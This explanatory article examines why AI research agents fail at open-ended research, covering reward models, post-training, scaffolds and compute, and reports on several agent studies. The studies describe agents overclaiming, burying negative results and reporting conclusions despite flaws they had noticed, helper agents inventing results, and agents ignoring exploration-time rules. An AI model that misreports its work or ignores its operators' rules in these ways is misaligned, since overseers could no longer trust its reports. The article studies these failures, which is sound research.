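# Why AI agents fail at open-ended research: reward models, training choices or compute

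## How research agents are trained, and the rival explanations for their failures

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and carries out a research project without a person directing each step. It can search the literature, write and run code, rent processors, read the results and draft a paper. Much of the interest in these agents is in using them for AI research, because many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do the work of improving their successors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on this assumption thin. Their trial is one of those from 2026 in which agents handled the engineering of a research project but failed at the research.

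The reason AI agents fail at open-ended research is disputed. The agents may have had too little computing power, or the reward models used in training may have scored research inaccurately. The training may have been aimed at other tasks, or the software around the agents may have been at fault. Each explanation places the problem at a different stage of building an agent, so it helps to know how developers build one.

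### Scored and open-ended research

Some research tasks have a fixed score. In PostTrainBench, a test for research agents, the agent has a set amount of time to train a small language model to answer more questions correctly. A program marks the answers. The agent may not know at the start which training recipe will work, but after every change it can run the questions again and keep the change if the score went up.

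In open-ended research, no fixed score shows whether the question has been answered, so the researcher must judge what to try and when to stop. For example, one question in the work of Kirgis and colleagues is how to design a detector that warns when the data reaching a model, in this case one that makes predictions from tables, no longer resemble the data it learned from. Anyone can score a finished detector on a given dataset, but the researcher must first choose the dataset and decide which existing methods make a fair comparison. If several ideas fail, the researcher must also decide whether the approach is hopeless or the test was too small to show anything.

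The boundary is not sharp, because a project that starts out open-ended becomes a scored one once the researcher settles on a measure. Some tests also fall near the boundary, such as MLS-Bench, which automatically scores agents' improvements to the methods used in known machine-learning systems. No one outside the leading laboratories knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues concede that steady improvement on well-specified objectives might account for a good deal of it.

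### Pretraining and imitation

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including a research paper. It is not yet much use as an assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question may well be another question.

Everything after this is post-training, which usually begins with imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests together with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. For an agent, the examples also contain tool use: a command in the right syntax, its output, and the next command. This stage can be brief. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Beam, a recent model, use SFT to set the format of answers and tool calls and to introduce some habits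 of reasoning. The model develops most of its ability in the next stage. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which documents an agent model small enough to run on a personal device, reports about one pass over each SFT dataset.

In imitation learning, the model learns from what the demonstrators did and gets no signal about its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning provides that signal by scoring the model's own outputs and raising the probability of those that scored well. The stages below differ mainly in what does the scoring.

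### Reward models and the RLHF objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two outputs a judge would prefer. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the process into supervised fine-tuning, the collection of preferences, the fitting of the reward model, and reinforcement learning proper. To collect preferences, developers show judges two answers to the same prompt and record which one they pick. The reward model has to turn these picks into a number for each answer, and the usual bridge between picks and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

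P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives them, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that judges prefer A. That chance rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the judges made.

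The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A reward model trained this way therefore has no fixed standard for "good enough". A judge who sees two worthless experiment plans must still pick one, and the reward model learns to score that one higher. A judge who has ten minutes and cannot run the experiment compares how the plans read, and may choose a bad plan because it reads well.

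With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π (the "policy") is the language model in training, x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over many prompts and answers. π_ref is the reference model, normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. To calculate it, one divides the new model's probability for each answer it produces by the reference model's probability for the same answer, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

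The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores are unreliable for answers very different from those. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd outputs that get high scores they don't deserve. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

The effect of β on the trained model's answers is easy to underestimate. The objective has an exact solution, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* uses as a step towards other training methods. In that solution, the new odds of A against B are the old odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and A scores one point higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, exactly the rate at which judges prefer it. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10),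 or about 22,000, and the model almost never gives B, even though judges preferred B more than a quarter of the time. Losing B hardly matters when the task is a polite email, but it may matter a good deal in a list of hypotheses, where B could be the one worth testing.

In practice, training only approaches this solution and may stop well short of it. It works by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the model in small steps. The best-known algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

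### Rewards from checks and from rubrics

For some tasks, a program can check whether the answer is right, so training doesn't require predicting a judge's opinion. *Tulu 3* (2024) named training on such tasks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming task, it can run unit tests. The model receives the reward only if its output passes, regardless of how well the output reads.

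This kind of scoring doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but a program can still cheat, for example by recognising the test inputs. The method also needs a known answer or a working test, which open-ended research lacks.

With rubric rewards, a grader model marks each output against a written list of weighted criteria. Suppose the output is a plan for an experiment, and the rubric gives 3 points for a control condition, 2 for a stated sample size and 5 for naming a result that would refute the hypothesis. A plan that meets every criterion except the sample size earns 8 points out of 10, a reward of 0.8. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a verifiable reward as the special case in which the rubric has a single criterion, with a weight of one, that a program can check.

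Rubrics are useful even where the right answer is known. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers combine them with verifiable rewards, for instance to penalise spurious steps in a mathematical argument that reaches the correct number. A more ambitious use is in fields with nothing to verify, where the quality of the training depends on who writes the rubric and what the grader can recognise. A grader can fairly easily check whether a plan names a result that would refute the hypothesis, but it is harder to judge whether the hypothesis is worth testing, which is closer to what a supervisor would want to know.

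Current training recipes combine all of these. *LoongSage* (2026), which describes a training framework for agents, reports that post-training is converging on a pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and that reinforcement learning is shifting towards tasks in which the model acts over many turns in an outside environment. In distillation, as used here, a student model produces text and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each token. Beam's developers train one expert model for agentic work and another for alignment, then use distillation to merge them.

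Beam's agentic training tasks cover mathematics, science and engineering, competitive programming, software engineering, terminal use, web search, general tool use and professional knowledge work. The list does not name research, although "professional knowledge work" might include some. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to solve scientific problems with tools. However, a list of subjects does not show whether the tasks are open-ended, because a task in biology can have a known answer just as a task in algebra can.

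The leading laboratories do not publish their full training methods. Open reports like these show fairly well which stages a frontier model goes through, but they are unreliable on how much of the training each stage takes up.

### The scaffold

A trained model only turns text into text. The software that makes it an agent is called a scaffold, or harness. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and the history so far, and the model returns some reasoning and, usually, a command. The scaffold then runs the command, adds the output to the history and sends everything back. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or a budget runs out.

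A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long project the scaffold must sometimes compress the history, which may cause the agent to lose an instruction or an early result. Many scaffolds let the agent start helper agents with a clean history, keep a log or ask another model for a review. The OpenClaw scaffold works with models from several companies. Codex is OpenAI's scaffold and suits OpenAI's models.

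Kirgis and colleagues use "scaffold overhang" to describe cases where a broken tool, a missing instruction or a missing check hides an ability the model has. This is a concern in any agent test, because a trial always measures the model and its scaffold together.

### Three kinds of compute

People often argue about whether agents have enough "compute" without saying which kind they mean. Training compute is the computation developers use to make the model, in both pretraining and post-training. Run-time compute is what the model uses to think and act during a task, and people usually count it in tokens or dollars. Experiment compute is the time on graphics processors (GPUs) that an agent may use to run its experiments. Time is a separate limit, so an agent can run out of days even with plenty of money left.

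The claim "compute is not the problem" may well be true of the tokens an agent uses on a project and false of the compute used to train it, or the other way round. If an agent stops with half its token budget unused, more tokens would probably not have saved that project. The model may still have had too little training, because longer reinforcement learning might be exactly what teaches a model to put its tokens to use. An agent that uses up its budget in two days may have needed more tokens or may have wasted the ones it had, and the accounts alone don't show which.

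A shortage of compute for experiments can look like bad judgement by the agent, because too few GPU hours force it to run small experiments, which give unreliable results. An observer can tell the two apart only by checking whether the agent had enough GPU hours to run larger experiments.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are worth separating because they predict different things.

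| Explanation | Where the fault lies | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute shortage | Too little training, or too little to spend on the task | Budgets run out, and quality rises with spending | Agents stop early with money left; extra spending brings more work of the same quality |
| Poor reward models | Scores in training favoured the wrong outputs | Changing the reward changes behaviour at equal compute | Behaviour stays the same under a different reward |
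| Misdirected post-training targets | Training rewarded other kinds of task | The same model does well on scored tasks and badly on open-ended ones | The model does about equally well on both |
| Scaffold faults | Tools, memory or instructions let the model down | A better harness repairs the failure | The same failure returns under an unrelated harness |

None of these predictions is a clean test. The prediction about misdirected targets is the weakest, because the same gap between scored and open-ended tasks would appear if open-ended tasks were simply harder, for people as well as for models. Pretraining could also produce the gap, since published papers mostly leave out dead ends and a model trained on them gets few examples of researchers giving up on an idea. A better test of whether post-training causes the gap would be to train copies of the same starting model towards different targets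 and compare them.

The idea that poor reward models cause these failures is easier to test, at least on open models, where researchers can change the reward while keeping the starting model and the number of training steps fixed. But a new reward often comes with new prompts and new examples, and then it is unclear which of them caused the difference in results. Scaffold comparisons have a similar problem when testers change the model along with the scaffold.

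More than one explanation can hold at once, and the explanations can be connected. Reinforcement learning uses compute, and the amount depends heavily on the task. A program can check a sum in a fraction of a second. If developers trained on week-long research projects, with sixteen attempts at each of a thousand questions, one pass would take 112,000 agent-days, or about three hundred agents working for a year, not counting the resources needed for the experiments. Each attempt would yield a single score for a week of decisions. If a laboratory trained on programming tasks instead because of these demands, a compute shortage would have led it to train its model on the wrong targets, so the explanations based on compute and training targets would both be correct.

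Rewards and targets are also hard to separate, because a laboratory that wants to train on open-ended research needs something to score it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a verifier able to reliably judge the quality of AI research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. But a grader that rejects every paper may be right every time and still be useless for training, because all attempts earn the same score and the model has no differences to learn from.

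In current debate, "RLHF" often stands loosely for all post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it "an important technical and storytelling tool". In the strict sense, it is one component among several. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, for example, it appears beside reasoning and agentic training within a single reinforcement-learning stage. Somebody who blames RLHF for the failures of research agents could mean either sense. A model trained only on verifiable rewards should be free of the fault if the complaint is about reward models that learned from human preferences, but it may have the fault as badly as any other model if the complaint is about post-training in general.

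## Two research agents that failed with most of their budget unspent

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a detailed record of two agents failing at open-ended research. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a finished paper that is not yet public. The agent works on the question alone, without the paper or its findings. The researchers who wrote the original then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

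The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to blind peer review, but peer review is noisy. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice given the same submissions to two separate committees, and the results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many generated papers and report only the acceptances. In a shadow evaluation, the graders have spent months on the question, and the agent can't look up the answer because it isn't online yet.

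The questions came from two submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas question was whether researchers can break a language model's "personality" into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN question was about a detector for shifting data and is named after a model that makes predictions from tables.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on the OpenClaw scaffold with extra-high reasoning. Each had five days, which the team later extended to six. Each also had $3,000 of API credit, GPU credit, a Linux machine and access to the open web. The original authors helped set these budgets at a level they thought sufficient for the question. The agents could check their spending and remaining time at any point. They could also start helper agents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form.

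### One run from start to finish

In the TabPFN run, the agent had to design an alarm for a prior-fitted network, which reads a table of labelled examples together with some unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels in one pass, with no further training. The network gives no warning when the unlabelled rows stop resembling the labelled ones. The alarm had to go off only when accuracy fell, not when the data changed harmlessly, and it could not use labels for the new data. The method also had to exploit a property specific to these networks, so that it would work worse, or not at all, on a conventional model.

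The agent began with its most ambitious ideas, which relied on signals from inside the network, such as how much attention the network gives each labelled example. It considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, mostly based on artificial shifts it had created. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but the agent never changed its basic approach again. It argued that no detector of this kind could exist and set out to write a negative-results paper.

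An agent that drops ideas after small tests risks discarding ones that work. If a test is so small that a working idea passes only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failure will discard that idea seven times in ten. The two agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis and worked down, so they tended to end with the weakest. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who followed the Personas run, noted that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

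The agent handled the engineering well. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, it found the cause and fixed it. Later, a replication on a second tabular model seemed to overturn the negative finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It put its draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and each round ended in a "Weak Reject". With 3.5 hours left, it stopped work and listed what it would do with more time, so the team gave it another 24 hours. It received one more "Weak Reject" and submitted the final version two hours before the new deadline, with 59% of its API budget (about $1,770) unspent.

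The agent made two main negative claims in the paper. The first was that no detector can catch a change in how labels depend on inputs if the inputs look the same. This is true but needs no experiment, because the detector sees only the new inputs, which look the same as before. The second was that signals from inside the network do no better than methods that ignore its internals. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper for the original authors, knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried do not work. He objected to the leap from a few failed signals to the conclusion that none could work, which he called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

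The agent also proposed a detector based on the network's confidence in its own predictions. It beat two published methods on artificial shifts, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real ones (guessing scores 0.5). Nguyen considered the detector a copy of earlier work. He gave the paper 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject", and gave his confidence in that verdict the highest rating.

### The grades and the graders

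The Personas paper scored slightly better, at 2 out of 6. Africa complained that the agent had picked its five traits by hand and used a weak measure of them. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then counted how many of the model's words were on a list associated with that trait. A model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. He did find it interesting that a model trained on the style of misaligned answers did not go on to give harmful ones.

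Both graders praised the agents' literature reviews and the way they handled hundreds of GPU hours of experiments. They also said the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents' problems began after the first results.

These graders were not blind. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they were coauthors of the study. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave that out of a real review. A blind reviewer could not have judged the agent by that standard.

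This may have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but it probably did not change the verdicts. The AI reviewer that saw only the PDF raised most of the same complaints and also called the traits "hand-picked". Some faults were also objective. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Members of the trial's core team are known for the view that runaway self-improvement by AI is not imminent, and they say this could have affected both the design and their reading of the logs. As a partial safeguard, they surveyed twelve collaborators before sharing any results. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak accept, but answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Seven thought a lack of creativity and judgement would be the main cause of any failure.

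Nine of the eleven respondents expected an engineering failure, in which an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but neither agent did. The collaborators still disagree about how to describe the failure they observed. Some call it a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning, and others "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents could not abandon an early conclusion.

### Five ways of failing, four explanations

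From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures. The last column below shows which of the rival explanations each one could fit.

| Failure | What the agents did | Explanations it could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | Drew broad conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked data | Reward models or training targets |
| Uncreative response to criticism | Added caveats and narrowed their claims | Reward models or training targets |
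| No backtracking | Reran experiments, but never restarted the project | Training targets; a scaffold that doesn't force a restart |
| Poor sense of resources | Stopped with most of the API budget left | Training targets or scaffold; hard to square with a compute shortage |
| Instruction drift | Broke page limits and ignored rules on exploration time | Scaffold, or the model's handling of long histories |

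Reward models and training targets appear often in the last column partly because the trial could not test them. The team used finished models and did not vary their training. Blaming training for these failures is therefore an inference from the agents' behaviour, which has several possible explanations. For example, an agent might answer criticism with caveats because graders in training rewarded admissions of weakness. It might equally have learned the habit in pretraining, from researchers who did the same in many published papers.

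Agents also give up early outside open-ended research. PostTrainBench has a fixed score, yet according to a note on its leaderboard, GPT-5.5 kept stopping before its time ran out, and the testers had to prompt it to continue each time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human text how long work takes, and do not account for an agent's ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. If they are right, giving up early has little to do with whether the task has a score.

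The design of the trial may also have contributed to the negative-results paper. The agents had to submit a paper, so one with six failed ideas may well write up the failures. This explains the form of the TabPFN paper better than its timing, because the agent gave up on its ideas when it still had most of the week to try others.

### Whether more compute would have helped

The trial's strongest evidence is against the idea that the agents failed because they ran short of compute during the project. The Personas agent used just over a third of its API budget, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. Neither used all the compute it had for experiments.

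The Personas agent had planned to compare three methods over 42 hours of exploration. It tested the first, saw some positive results and settled on it after about 5 hours. The team had seen the same haste in pilot runs, so it had told agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a helper agent judged that they had explored enough. Both agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time early on but later ignored them.

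The graders mostly objected to the agents' choices of data, measures and comparisons. Africa also called the training data small, but the agent had the money to enlarge it.

The original authors did spend far longer on their papers and use many more GPU hours, but each agent had to answer only one question from a larger paper. Kirgis and colleagues think that with more time the agents would have written longer papers with the same central faults.

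Run-time compute still played some part. In two pilot runs on the same questions, the team used Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off. Those agents skimmed the literature, finished within a few days and wrote much worse papers, which the team did not think worth sending to the original authors. The pilots also had the same basic failures as the main runs. The team tentatively thinks that more reasoning at each step might help, but that more time or money would not change much.

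In a further run, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. If the agent stopped while budget remained, a loop had another copy of the model review the draft and then sent the agent back to work. This agent did spend its $3,000, in just over two days, with almost 100 hours still to go. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses. By the time it began to scale up its best candidate, it had used most of its tokens, and it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing.

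The team reported that the paper had many of the same faults, including experiments too small to support a conclusion and no new contribution. The agent did find and use a dataset with a real-world shift, which the Opus agents had mostly neglected. This agent did run out of budget, so another $3,000 might have improved its paper. Trials with larger budgets test that directly. But the two models misjudged the same budget in opposite directions, which suggests that planning the spending was as much of a problem as the amount.

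None of this concerns training compute. A rough way to check its effect would be to repeat the trial with a stronger model, but the team could not use Anthropic's best. They report that Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model the company had trained. Fable 5 has safety classifiers that screen for restricted subjects. It scores about as well as Mythos 5 when they do not trigger and close to Opus 4.8 when they do.

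These restrictions make Fable 5 hard to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators running a set of long agentic tasks reported that the model refused about 35% of them and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. If Fable 5 did poorly on AI research, the cause could be the restrictions or Opus 4.8, so the result would not show what a stronger model can do. The trial's results apply to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the team plans to repeat the trial with newer models.

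### Reviews that kept saying no

The reviewing helper warned the agents repeatedly, never accepting a draft in about fifteen rounds. Its ratings were too lenient, mostly "Weak Reject" for papers that the human graders rejected outright, but it found the right faults. On the TabPFN paper, it wrote that a null result over "six hand-designed statistics" did not show that internal signals have no advantage, which was Nguyen's main objection.

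The agents did not seriously act on these points. The reviews mixed fatal problems with many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. When reviewers questioned whether an experiment was sound, the agents narrowed the claim and added qualifications until they could describe the paper as "honest". They also made too much of good news. Both cited in their final reports that one outside review tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, had recommended accepting early drafts, although the other reviewers disagreed.

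Kirgis and colleagues read this as a "generator-verifier gap", meaning the models are better at judging research than at producing it. Their inference that a reliable verifier could drive reinforcement learning depends on this gap. They are cautious here because both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

The verdicts alone would also have been useless as a reward, because the TabPFN agent received the same verdict ten times in a row. The written comments contained more information, so a finer score might still be useful. Experiments that change the training are needed to find out whether training on a learned judge improves research.

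### Testing the findings on larger samples

Two papers are a very small sample. If agents had a 30% chance of acceptance on each question, as the median survey respondent guessed, and the two outcomes were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time. The grades alone therefore don't rule out agents that succeed fairly often. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay by two members of the core team, calls the findings tentative and lists a larger sample among the next steps.

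The logs are stronger evidence than the grades because the same failures appeared in all five runs, including the pilots and the Codex check. Two larger studies help show how far these failures generalise.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. In each task, the agent sees what earlier work had established and what remained puzzling, but not the paper's method or findings. The researchers ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on every task, for a total of 800 runs. Experts read complete runs and sorted what went wrong into 45 patterns. An AI judge with access to the code, logs and data then checked all 800 runs for these patterns.

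In 82.5% of runs, the most common pattern, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. In one run, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network. Its abstract opened by reporting that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. The agent knew this and called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review section. Retraining the network would have taken little work, but the agent didn't retrain it or revise the abstract.

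This closely matches what the Opus agents did with their reviews, so bad luck with two questions is unlikely to explain their failures. Engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the 12,712 faults the judge recorded, which fits the smooth engineering in the shadow evaluations.

The match is weaker for backtracking. Failures to change the plan, such as stopping early or sticking with a failed approach, made up only about 3% of recorded faults. This may be partly because a judge can easily quote a flaw in what an agent wrote, but has little to quote when an agent never considers starting again.

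The two studies also differ on how honest their agents were. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking and describe agents that dropped attractive claims when the data went against them. Fei and colleagues found that agents overclaimed and buried negative results in 78.1% of runs. Definitions explain some of the difference, because Kirgis and colleagues counted only deception that would win a high score for an unsupported result. They had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers, and it caught five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported results.

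The frequencies in AutoResearchEval are approximate. On a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed well with human experts, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers are less confident about the patterns that require judging the agent's self-awareness, including the most common one. They ran every agent under fixed limits on time and tokens, so they cannot rule out that pressure from these limits caused some of the early stopping and shallow searching.

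The other study, *ResearchGym* (2026), by Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, took five papers from 2025 conferences, kept each paper's data, code and comparison methods, and removed its new method. The agent had to invent a replacement that beat the strongest existing method (the baseline). An agent running GPT-5, an older model, had three attempts per paper, with 12 hours and $10 for each attempt. It beat the baseline in 1 of 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In the successful attempt, it also beat the original paper's result on one of the task's two measures, scoring 0.589 against 0.463.

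These tasks are not open-ended, because the agent could call a scoring program at any time. GPT-5 still failed almost every time, which counts against the idea that agents fail at research only when they have no score to work towards. AutoResearchEval has 70 open-ended tasks and 30 with a numerical target, but Fei and colleagues decline to compare the two groups because the tasks differ in field and in the kind of contribution required.

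Garikaparthi and colleagues then tried to find out what limited the agent. They resumed the best attempt at each task with another 12 hours and $10, but the agent spent most of the extra time on retries. They also ran attempts in which they gave the agent the core idea of the withheld method. In a task on learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent with the hint reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the baseline and 88.0% for the withheld method. In another task, the hint was to train a generator of synthetic experience. The agent interpreted the hint correctly, but its generator never produced any data.

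In ResearchGym, the agents had more trouble carrying out ideas than finding them. In the shadow evaluations, the agents could carry out nearly any idea they chose, but they chose poor ones. The newer model used in the shadow evaluations is one likely reason for the difference, although a budget 300 times larger must also have made the engineering easier.

### Whether a better scaffold could repair the failures

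Eleven of the twelve survey respondents thought a stronger scaffold would or might rescue a failed run. OpenClaw did have a bug in how it handled the reasoning of Anthropic's models, which crashed the session. The team's fix restarted the agent with a short note and a pointer to its project files, but the agent lost the rest of its context. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the Personas run.

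Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two papers were about equally poor. This argument is weak because the questions were different and the run with more resets got the lower grade. The Codex run is better evidence, since it used the same TabPFN question on another company's scaffold and ended with similar failures. But it also used a different model, so it doesn't show how Opus 4.8 would have done on a scaffold without the bug.

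OpenClaw was good enough for demanding engineering. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes the first experiment in the same project, in which OpenClaw with the earlier Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store. In the research trials, the scaffold also allowed an agent to start afresh by giving the question to a helper that had no information about the failed attempts. Both agents used helpers constantly, but rarely to start afresh.

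After the pilot runs, the team also gave Fable 5 the full logs and a description of what had gone wrong, and asked it to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the underlying problems. Because Anthropic limits the model's AI research ability, this result may be weak evidence of how a stronger model would do on the same task.

The same patterns appear in all eight combinations of model and scaffold, so Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to the models. Their design does not quite support this, because no model ran on more than one scaffold. Six ran on Claude Code, one on Codex and one on Gemini CLI. The main patterns persist when the model changes within Claude Code, but they might not if the scaffold changed. The researchers say that they did not test whether a better scaffold could make up for the deficit.

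Garikaparthi and colleagues come closer to such a test. Codex with GPT-5.2 averaged 62% of the original authors' scores, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 averaged 24%, and their own scaffold with GPT-5 averaged 39%. Each scaffold used a different model, and the two commercial ones also had double the budget. But in one comparison they kept GPT-5 and changed only the tools, letting the agent run several experiments in parallel, and the average fell from 39% to 13%. On one task the agent started three jobs, assumed from their empty logs that the jobs had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. The 13% average comes from few runs, so it shows only that a useful tool can lower scores when the model uses it badly.

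Fei and colleagues also suggest which failures a scaffold could repair. If an agent writes that its result is uninterpretable, the scaffold can reject the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. This would catch the most common failure pattern they found. But if the agent never thinks of a second hypothesis, the scaffold has nothing to check. They expect that failure to depend on the model.

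The shadow evaluations fall between these two cases. The loop around GPT-5.6 Sol kept the agent from stopping early, but the paper was still poor. The Opus agents, however, thought of other hypotheses and wrote them down before dropping them. A scaffold could prevent an agent from dropping a hypothesis until it has run a test of a certain size. The agent would still have to choose data that made the test fair, and both graders found the worst mistakes in the choice of data.

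## Three tests of whether more compute or spending helps

The agents in the shadow evaluations left most of their money unspent, even though the team had encouraged them to use it up, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. A larger budget would probably not have saved those two papers, but it might help an agent that spends what it gets. Finding out requires distinguishing an agent's level of performance, which is how good its work is at a given budget, from its marginal return, which is how much the work improves when the budget grows. Arguments about compute often miss this distinction.

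Suppose two agents each earn 2 out of 10 for a paper that cost $3,000. With $6,000, the first agent still earns 2 and the second earns 5. Both perform at a low level on $3,000, but only the first has a flat return to spending, and a trial that stops at $3,000 can't tell them apart. If q(s) is the quality of the work after an agent has spent s dollars, the level is q(s), and the marginal return on the next Δ dollars is

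(q(s + Δ) − q(s)) / Δ

A low score at a single budget fits all three explanations (reward models, training choices and compute) equally well. Testing whether more compute or spending helps therefore requires running the same agent on the same task, with the same scoring, at two or more budgets. If the score doesn't rise with the budget, that is evidence against the compute explanation, but only for the kind of compute that the testers varied.

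### ResearchArena: the same agent on faster processors

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial agents on a minimal scaffold called ResearchArena. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.4, while Kimi Code used K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent received short guidelines and the name of a computer science field, such as computer vision or operating system design. The agent then had to find an idea, plan and run the experiments, and write the paper. The three agents each made three attempts per field across 13 fields, producing 117 papers for about $1,000, or roughly $9 per paper.

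At first, Claude Code's papers got respectable scores, but from a tool that separates good papers from bad ones poorly. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had rated early drafts favorably in the shadow evaluations, gave the papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. On the same tool, human submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, averaged 5.59 if accepted and 5.34 if rejected. That is a gap of 0.25 points, whereas human reviewers had scored the same two groups 1.52 points apart.

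The researchers therefore had all three agents review every paper with access to its code and logs. The average scores fell to about 4.6 for Claude Code, 4.5 for Codex and 3.4 for Kimi Code. Claude Code's best paper averaged 6, below the acceptance score of 8 set in the reviewers' instructions. Zhang and colleagues also inspected the papers and experiments themselves and concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue.

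They classed about half of the papers as "underpowered", meaning that the experiments were too limited to support the paper's claims. An agent might use one small dataset where the question called for several, or run a comparison only once when chance could change the result. A shortage of compute for experiments would produce this fault, so it was worth testing whether better hardware removed it.

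The main runs used a single RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory. Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on H100s, data-centre processors with 80 GB each, in the eight fields that need a GPU. Three attempts per field produced 24 new papers. The average score from the reviewers who could see the code fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was Codex's skill at designing experiments, not compute.

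The quarter-point drop means little. Reviewers could give only even scores, so if three agents reviewed each of the 24 papers, the drop is equivalent to nine of the 72 reviews being two points lower. The safest reading is that the faster processors brought no visible improvement.

Even this result is hard to interpret, because the researchers "matched" the budget to the earlier runs without saying whether they meant hours or dollars. Codex could have done much more computation on an H100 in the same number of hours, but the same dollars would have bought fewer hours on the more expensive processor, so its total computation might have grown only slightly. The paper also gives the new hardware as one H100 in one place and eight in another, so the size of the increase is uncertain by a factor of eight.

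Codex was also the agent least likely to benefit from faster GPUs. Its papers were underpowered about as often in fields that need only a CPU (40%) as in fields that need a GPU (42%), so slow GPUs can hardly have been the main reason. Codex also planned only 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and a faster GPU can't add experiments to the plan. It often presented its work as a pilot study.

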